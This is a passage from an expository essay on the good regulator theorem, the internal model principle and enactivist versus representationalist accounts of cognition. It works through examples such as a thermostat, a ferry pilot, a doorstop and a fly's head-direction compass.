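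Both cases leave out nearly everything else in the surroundings. The ring carries only one angle, with no distances or objects, and the pillars stand on an otherwise empty plane. Position needs at least two more variables. In *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) review evidence that the brain keeps these on an attractor as well. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Their joint activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in which each circle tracks movement in one direction. Walls distort the grid pattern, and moving to another room can change it abruptly. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how landmarks, walls, the animal's own movement and the connections between neurons act together on such an attractor.

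## Theorems that a good regulator has a model

Researchers had to look inside flies to find their compass, but others have tried to prove, without examining particular systems, that anything that successfully regulates its surroundings must have a model of them. If such a proof held for every regulator, the governor, the walking leg and the circle–diamond agent would all have models that the dynamicists overlooked.

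### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known theorem of this kind is partly the work of Ashby, whose *Design for a Brain* had given the dynamicists many of their ideas. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary from shot to shot. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and gun are the system, and together they determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

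H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z.

Suppose that the current pushes a ferry one metre left or one metre right, each half the time, and that the pilot can steer one metre either way. If the pilot always steers left, the ferry ends up two metres off course half the time and on course otherwise, so the entropy of its final position is 1 bit. If the pilot steers against the current, the ferry is always on course and the entropy is zero. The better pilot's action is a function of the current. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator, like this pilot, always takes exactly one action in each state of the system.

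The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. By favouring one action, the regulator could make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy, which contradicts its being optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can keep one action for each state and discard the rest without changing the outcomes, which leaves a function from states to actions.

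Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only some good regulators, although they concluded that every regulator, including the brain, must model what it regulates. A pilot who tosses a coin to choose between two identical rudders does as well as anyone, but this pilot's actions are not a function of the current. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators but set them aside as "unnecessarily complex".

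Being a "model" in their sense also requires very little. If the ferry runs along a cable that the current cannot move, a pilot who never touches the rudder is optimal. This pilot counts as a model of the current because a constant response is still a function of the current. The measure of success does not depend on which outcomes are good. A pilot who always lands ten metres from the pier produces outcomes with zero entropy, which is the best possible score.

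The proof does not mention the regulator's inner states either. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post by johnswentworth (2021), gives conditions under which an optimal regulator needs a model inside it. The regulator receives some information early and can keep only a compressed record of it. Later it learns which of many tasks it has to perform. If every difference in the system's state matters for at least one task, the record has to preserve everything the early information revealed about that state. An earlier fix by the same writer, discussed in *a generalization of the good regulator theorem*, covers a regulator that sees only part of what determines the system's state. Beer and Williams's agent, which had to compare a probe with a cue that was already gone, comes close to meeting the stricter 2021 conditions. The governor does not, because it has a single task and its arms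 follow the spindle throughout.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that react only to errors. A cow produces more heat when its blood cools, but by then the blood is already colder. Nerves in the skin do better because they respond to cold air before it affects the blood. Control engineers showed, however, that a regulator that receives only the error can eventually remove it completely if the disturbance follows a fixed pattern that the regulator can itself produce. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976) called this the internal model principle.

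Let x be the temperature of a room above the level its owner wants, q the heat from a heater, and d the heat lost to a draught, with

dx/dt = −x + q − d.

Suppose the draught is constant at 5. A heater that responds in proportion to the error, with q = −4x, settles at x = −1, so the room stays one degree too cold. Watt's governor has the same fault, since the engine's speed depends on the load. A heater that obeys dq/dt = −x settles only at x = 0, and it then keeps supplying 5. With no error, its equation is dq/dt = 0, which is also the equation of a constant draught.

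If the draught varies as d = 5 sin t, that heater lets the temperature swing by 5 degrees either way, which is worse than the 3.5 degrees with no control at all. A heater with one more variable removes the swing entirely:

dq/dt = v − x

dv/dt = −q.

When x is zero, these are the equations of the weight on a frictionless spring, and their solutions have the same period as the draught. So the heater can keep supplying 5 sin t even when the error is zero. The error while the room settles gives the heater's oscillation the right size and timing.

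Wonham (2018) states the principle as two assertions about a very general class of systems. The first is that a controller has an internal model if it works from the error and regulates perfectly. The second is that a controller must both use the error and have an internal model if it has to keep regulating perfectly when the system's properties change slightly. For example, a heater permanently set to 5 would cancel a constant draught of 5 without feedback, but it would no longer fully cancel the draught if it lost a little power.

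This theorem establishes real structure inside the regulator, but only under strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states them for systems that change in discrete steps. The environment, which is the source of the disturbances, must run by itself, unaffected by the regulator. The regulator must have access to the full state of the thing it regulates. Wherever the whole system starts, it must eventually reach the target states and stay there, and from then on the regulator must run without responding to anything. Under these conditions, the regulator is a simplified copy of the whole system. Making it a copy of the environment alone requires the further assumption that each environment state occurs with exactly one state of everything else.

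Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate in practice. They also point out that a controller that has to stay within a margin despite noise must keep reacting, which violates the condition about running alone. A cyclist in a gusty wind must keep reacting in this way, as must most animals, which also see only part of their surroundings and change them by acting.

### Agents and environments as coupled machines

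The same group of researchers later proved a theorem without these assumptions, by changing what "model" means. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe agent and environment as two machines that take turns. In state x the agent performs the action r(x). The environment then moves from its state y to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s, both fixed by a function e:

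e(y, r(x)) = (y′, s).

Finally, the agent moves to the new state u(x, s). The agent and environment together form an autonomous system in the mathematical sense, with pairs (x, y) as its states.

An observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs that count as success. G may concern the environment, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees, or the agent, such as Ashby's limits on blood pressure. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside, so if (x, y) is in R, the next pair is too. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists, so a good regulator can succeed from some starting points and fail from others.

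Now imagine a person who knows only that the environment's state is somewhere in a set B. The person performs action a and receives reading s. The states that remain possible are

update(B, a, s) = all y′ such that e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B.

A belief map ψ assigns to each agent state x a set ψ(x) of environment states, which the observer takes the agent to consider possible. The map is *consistent* if the agent's states change as the person's beliefs would, for every x and s:

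update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The condition permits forgetting, because the agent's new beliefs may leave open possibilities that the evidence rules out, but they may not exclude any that the evidence allows.

An agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and acting so that, by those beliefs, it goes on succeeding. To see why, take a regulating set R and let ψ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. R keeps the system inside exactly when, for every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The successors of all the y in ψ(x) that produce the same reading s form the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so this condition is the same as the consistency condition on beliefs. R lies within G exactly when, in each state, everything the agent considers possible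 counts as success.

Virgo and colleagues consider deterministic systems and use sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. They say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems.

### One thermostat, nine sets of beliefs

A thermostat is simple enough that we can list every case. At each step the temperature rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. The sensor then reads "low" at 2 or below and "high" at 3 or above, and the thermostat switches the heater on after a low reading and off after a high one. Suppose temperatures from 1 to 4 count as success.

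From (on, 2) the temperature rises to 3, the sensor reads high, and the heater goes off. From (off, 3) it falls to 2, and the heater comes on again. These two pairs form a cycle, and the system ends up in it wherever it starts, so the cycle is an attractor. It is also a regulating set, which gives the beliefs

on = {2}, off = {3}.

One can also include the pairs (on, 1) and (off, 4), each of which leads into the cycle after one step. The same thermostat then has the beliefs

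on = {1, 2}, off = {3, 4}.

Both maps are consistent, but they describe different ways of reasoning. Under the smaller map, the thermostat never needs its sensor. If it starts out certain that the temperature is 2 and then heats, it can conclude without a reading that the temperature is 3. Under the larger map, the temperature after heating could be 2 or 3, and the thermostat needs the reading to tell which. Once it has concluded that the temperature is 2, it forgets this and again allows for 1. Baltieri and colleagues found that the internal models of control theory all produce beliefs like those of the smaller map, which change in step with the world but do not depend on input.

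The largest regulating set gives on = {1, 2, 3} and off = {2, 3, 4}. Every regulating set must contain the cycle. It may also contain (on, 1), with or without the pair (off, 2) that leads to it, and (off, 4), with or without (on, 3). These two options are independent, so there are nine regulating sets, and therefore nine belief maps for the same device, room and goal. If the observer had counted only 2 and 3 as success, there would be only one map.

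The choice of map affects the error test. Suppose a draught cools the room from 3 to 2 while the heater is off. An observer who chose off = {3} will say the thermostat is now wrong about the temperature, and one who chose off = {2, 3, 4} will say it is right. No measurement of the thermostat or the room can settle which observer is correct.

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little the theorem requires. A doorstop has one state, no sensors and one action, which is to be there. If it keeps a door open, the theorem applies, and the doorstop can be interpreted as "believing" that the door is in one of the states in R. This belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. They call the model trivial and say that taking the interpretation seriously is not necessarily a good idea.

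Their example at the other extreme is a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's inner state depends on what the search finds and also guides the search, so the theorem should yield beliefs that follow the progress of the case. They place many simple agents, including Beer's, between the two extremes. A simulation of the circle–diamond agent runs in discrete steps, so the theorem applies to it. An observer can assign to each state of the agent's network the object shapes and positions from which a trial will end well. This is consistent with Beer's finding that no neuron represents the object's width to the rest of the network, because the theorem does not restrict how the parts of an agent use one another's states.

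Virgo and colleagues argue that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. The observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which regulating set explains how it achieves that goal. The theorem even allows the observer to interpret the agent as having beliefs about an environment other than the one it is in. They compare this to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They add that the observer's choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. For example, an observer cannot consistently interpret the thermostat as believing that the temperature is always 1.

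### Does either side win?

If having representations only meant admitting a consistent belief map, representationalists would be right, but a doorstop would have representations too. The result is therefore too general to help in the dispute over the governor. Enactivists get some support from the order of explanation, since the beliefs are derived from the dynamics and the behaviour can be derived without them. The theorem does count against a stronger enactivist claim, that the language of models does not fit systems that work by coupling. Virgo and colleagues suggest that models and coupling are two aspects of the same thing. Hutto and Myin can accept this too, because the content comes from an observer who has language.

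The theorem is more informative if we ask what all of an agent's belief maps have in common. The thermostat's share only that the temperature may be 2 when the heater is on and 3 when it is off. Those of a fly with a compass share more. Suppose an observer counts the fly as successful only if, ten seconds after a gust turns it in the dark, it is back within 10 degrees of its course. The fly turns until the bump reaches the goal position, so an error in the bump becomes an error in the course. No regulating set can then include a state in which the bump is more than 10 degrees off. Every belief map must therefore assign non-overlapping sets of headings to bump positions more than 20 degrees apart, whichever regulating set the observer prefers.

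The observer still chooses the goal, but that choice leaves little freedom in the interpretation. Demanding goals seem to play the same role here as the many tasks in johnswentworth's argument. Virgo and colleagues see a related project in machine learning, where Richens and colleagues (2025) have worked on extracting world models from agents trained on multiple tasks.

### The least structure that an agent needs

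One can also ask how much structure is necessary, and an enactivist programme has tried to answer this without attributing content to the agent. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, ask what the mathematics of cognition would look like if even the radical enactivists were to accept it. Their central notion is *sufficiency*. Suppose that we attach a label h(x) to each joint state x of body and environment, such as what the agent smells there. The labelling is sufficient if, for any two states x and y and any action m,

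h(x) = h(y) implies h(x∗m) = h(y∗m),

where x∗m is the state that follows x after action m. The present label and the next action then determine the next label. If a labelling is not sufficient, one can split its labels until it is. Weinstein and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system there is exactly one way to do this with the fewest distinctions.

Their example is a row of five cells that smells bad at both ends. The labels "smells" and "does not smell" are not enough, because the third and fourth cells would share a label, but a step to the right leads to the smell only from the fourth. An agent that can step left or right needs five labels, one for each cell. Another agent can go forward or turn round, so it has ten states, one for each cell and direction. It also needs only five labels, but they record how far it is short of or past the middle in the direction it faces. It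 has the same label when it faces the wall at either end, because no sequence of moves would let it find out which end it is at.

Weinstein and colleagues say that the two agents *enact* different worlds in one physical environment. This puts Varela, Thompson and Rosch's claim that organism and world specify each other into a form that anyone can check. A realist has little to dispute here, because the row and its smells are the same for both agents, and the categories follow from these and the agent's body.

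Sufficiency describes the joint system from outside, and the agent need not contain the labels. But Weinstein and colleagues wrote a program that finds labels from actions and sensations alone. It splits a label when the same label and action have led to different results, and merges labels that keep behaving alike. In a maze with 15 states and cheese at some of the exits, it reached the minimal labelling after 364 steps on average over 20 runs. These labels are inner states from which one can predict what comes next. The simulated mouse moves at random, so nothing uses the labels to find the cheese, and so they fail the stand-in test. If the mouse did use them, an enactivist would find it harder to say why they are not representations.

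Predicting the result of every action also takes more structure than succeeding at a task. For the thermostat's room, a sufficient refinement of "between 1 and 4" needs a separate label for every temperature, because enough steps up or down will tell any two temperatures apart. The thermostat needs only two states because it has to keep the room within limits, not predict what other actions would do. Weinstein and colleagues define a weaker notion, strategic sufficiency, which requires only that an agent could use the sensor to reach a goal. Several minimal solutions can meet this requirement, and they interpret these as different adaptations to the same demands. Knowing the task is therefore not always enough to deduce an animal's internal structure.

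Some of the structure may also be in the body. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, describes a simplified octopus, the "tetrapus", whose only hard part is its beak. It feels its way along a wall, and when a tentacle reaches far enough through a hole to bend on the other side, the tetrapus pulls its whole body through. The middle of the tentacle is as thick as the beak, so the tentacle can bend there only if the beak will fit. Weinstein objects to saying that the tetrapus "knows" it will fit, because its success depends mostly on the tentacle's geometry and very little on its inner states. A representationalist can answer that the bend is a stand-in, outside the head, for the size of the hole, as the position of Williams's agents stood in for the size of an object. The stand-in can also be wrong if a tentacle has worn thin.

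Comparing bodies and environments in this way requires a model in which one can change either without redefining the other. The usual formalism does not allow this, because its "external" states include the agent's body. If the agent grows a limb, the functions for movement, sensing and the choice of action all change, and the model does not relate the new functions to the old. In a G-system, agent and environment each compute a contribution to the variables they share, and a fixed operation combines the two, as forces add up in physics, so one can put the same agent in a different environment.

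Weinstein proves that a system can split into two such parts over one time step but not over two. The example has four variables, each 0 or 1. After two steps, a shared variable is 1 if either or both of two others were 1, one belonging only to the agent and the other only to the environment. If the parts' contributions are added, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, no pair of contributions gives this rule. Weinstein takes this to support the enactivist intuition that perception over hundreds of milliseconds may not divide into what the agent does and what the environment does, even though the signals do over a few milliseconds. The example is correct, but it depends on how the contributions are combined. If the shared variable takes the larger of the two contributions instead, the system also splits over two steps.

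### The free energy principle

Friston's free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, also seems to offer a general theorem. It concerns any system that stays distinct from its surroundings, and it describes the boundary as a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of variables such that, once their values are known, the outside carries no further information about the inside.

A jar of water in a room can have a model of the room. Suppose that, given the temperature of the glass, the water's temperature is independent of the room's. Each glass temperature has a corresponding average water temperature and average room temperature, and pairing these averages gives a map from inside to outside. Under this map, the water's state is an estimate of the room's. Friston's theory uses a map of this kind, and Virgo and colleagues remark that it resembles their ψ. Their work began partly as an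 attempt to avoid the approximations behind one of Friston's papers, but they do not know whether the two results are precisely related.

The jar shows why it matters what such a map means. Conant and Ashby argued that a regulator *is* a model, because its actions are a function of the system's states. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret it as *having* one. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* replies to Bruineberg and colleagues, who distinguish between Markov blankets as a statistician's tool and as real boundaries in nature, and warn against moving from one to the other. The reply treats these as the ends of a continuum. A modeller can start with a blanket as a tool and add features of the particular system, such as the processes by which a cell produces its membrane, to make more specific claims about real causes. On this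 view, having a model is also a matter of degree. The proposal is reasonable, but since even the jar has a blanket, the evidence for the stronger claim comes from the added features and their predictions.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued in 2022 that the principle conflicts with enactivism, although many people had presented the two as natural partners. They objected, among other things, that a blanket is a pattern of statistical independence, whereas an autopoietic system makes its own boundary and depends on it. The glass meets the statistical condition, but the water does nothing to maintain the glass. The ring in Varela, Maturana and Uribe's automaton is a boundary in the enactivists' sense, because links made inside the ring repair it.

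They also object to the assumption of a steady state, in which the long-run probabilities of a system's states stay constant, because an organism's history can change which states are open to it. A child who learns to read can be affected by marks on paper in new ways, and the laws that described the child before may no longer apply. A defender of the principle can treat such changes as additional slow variables in a larger system. But the steady state then belongs to that larger system, over a period that may be much longer than a life, and we can learn little about the child from it.

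This objection has less force against Virgo and colleagues' theorem, because a regulating set need not be a steady state, and a system can move through one forever without repeating itself. But their machines have a fixed list of possible states, so an enactivist who thinks nobody could write such a list in advance will object to both theories.

Virgo and colleagues concede a good deal about the boundary and the goal. They suggest that the goal might not have to be left to an observer if the good set contained all the states in which the system still exists. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul have worked out which states those are for a glider in the Game of Life. With small changes to the order of events, the theorem would then assign to each of the glider's 16 states a set of surroundings in which the glider survives indefinitely, though an observer would still have to choose among the regulating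 sets.
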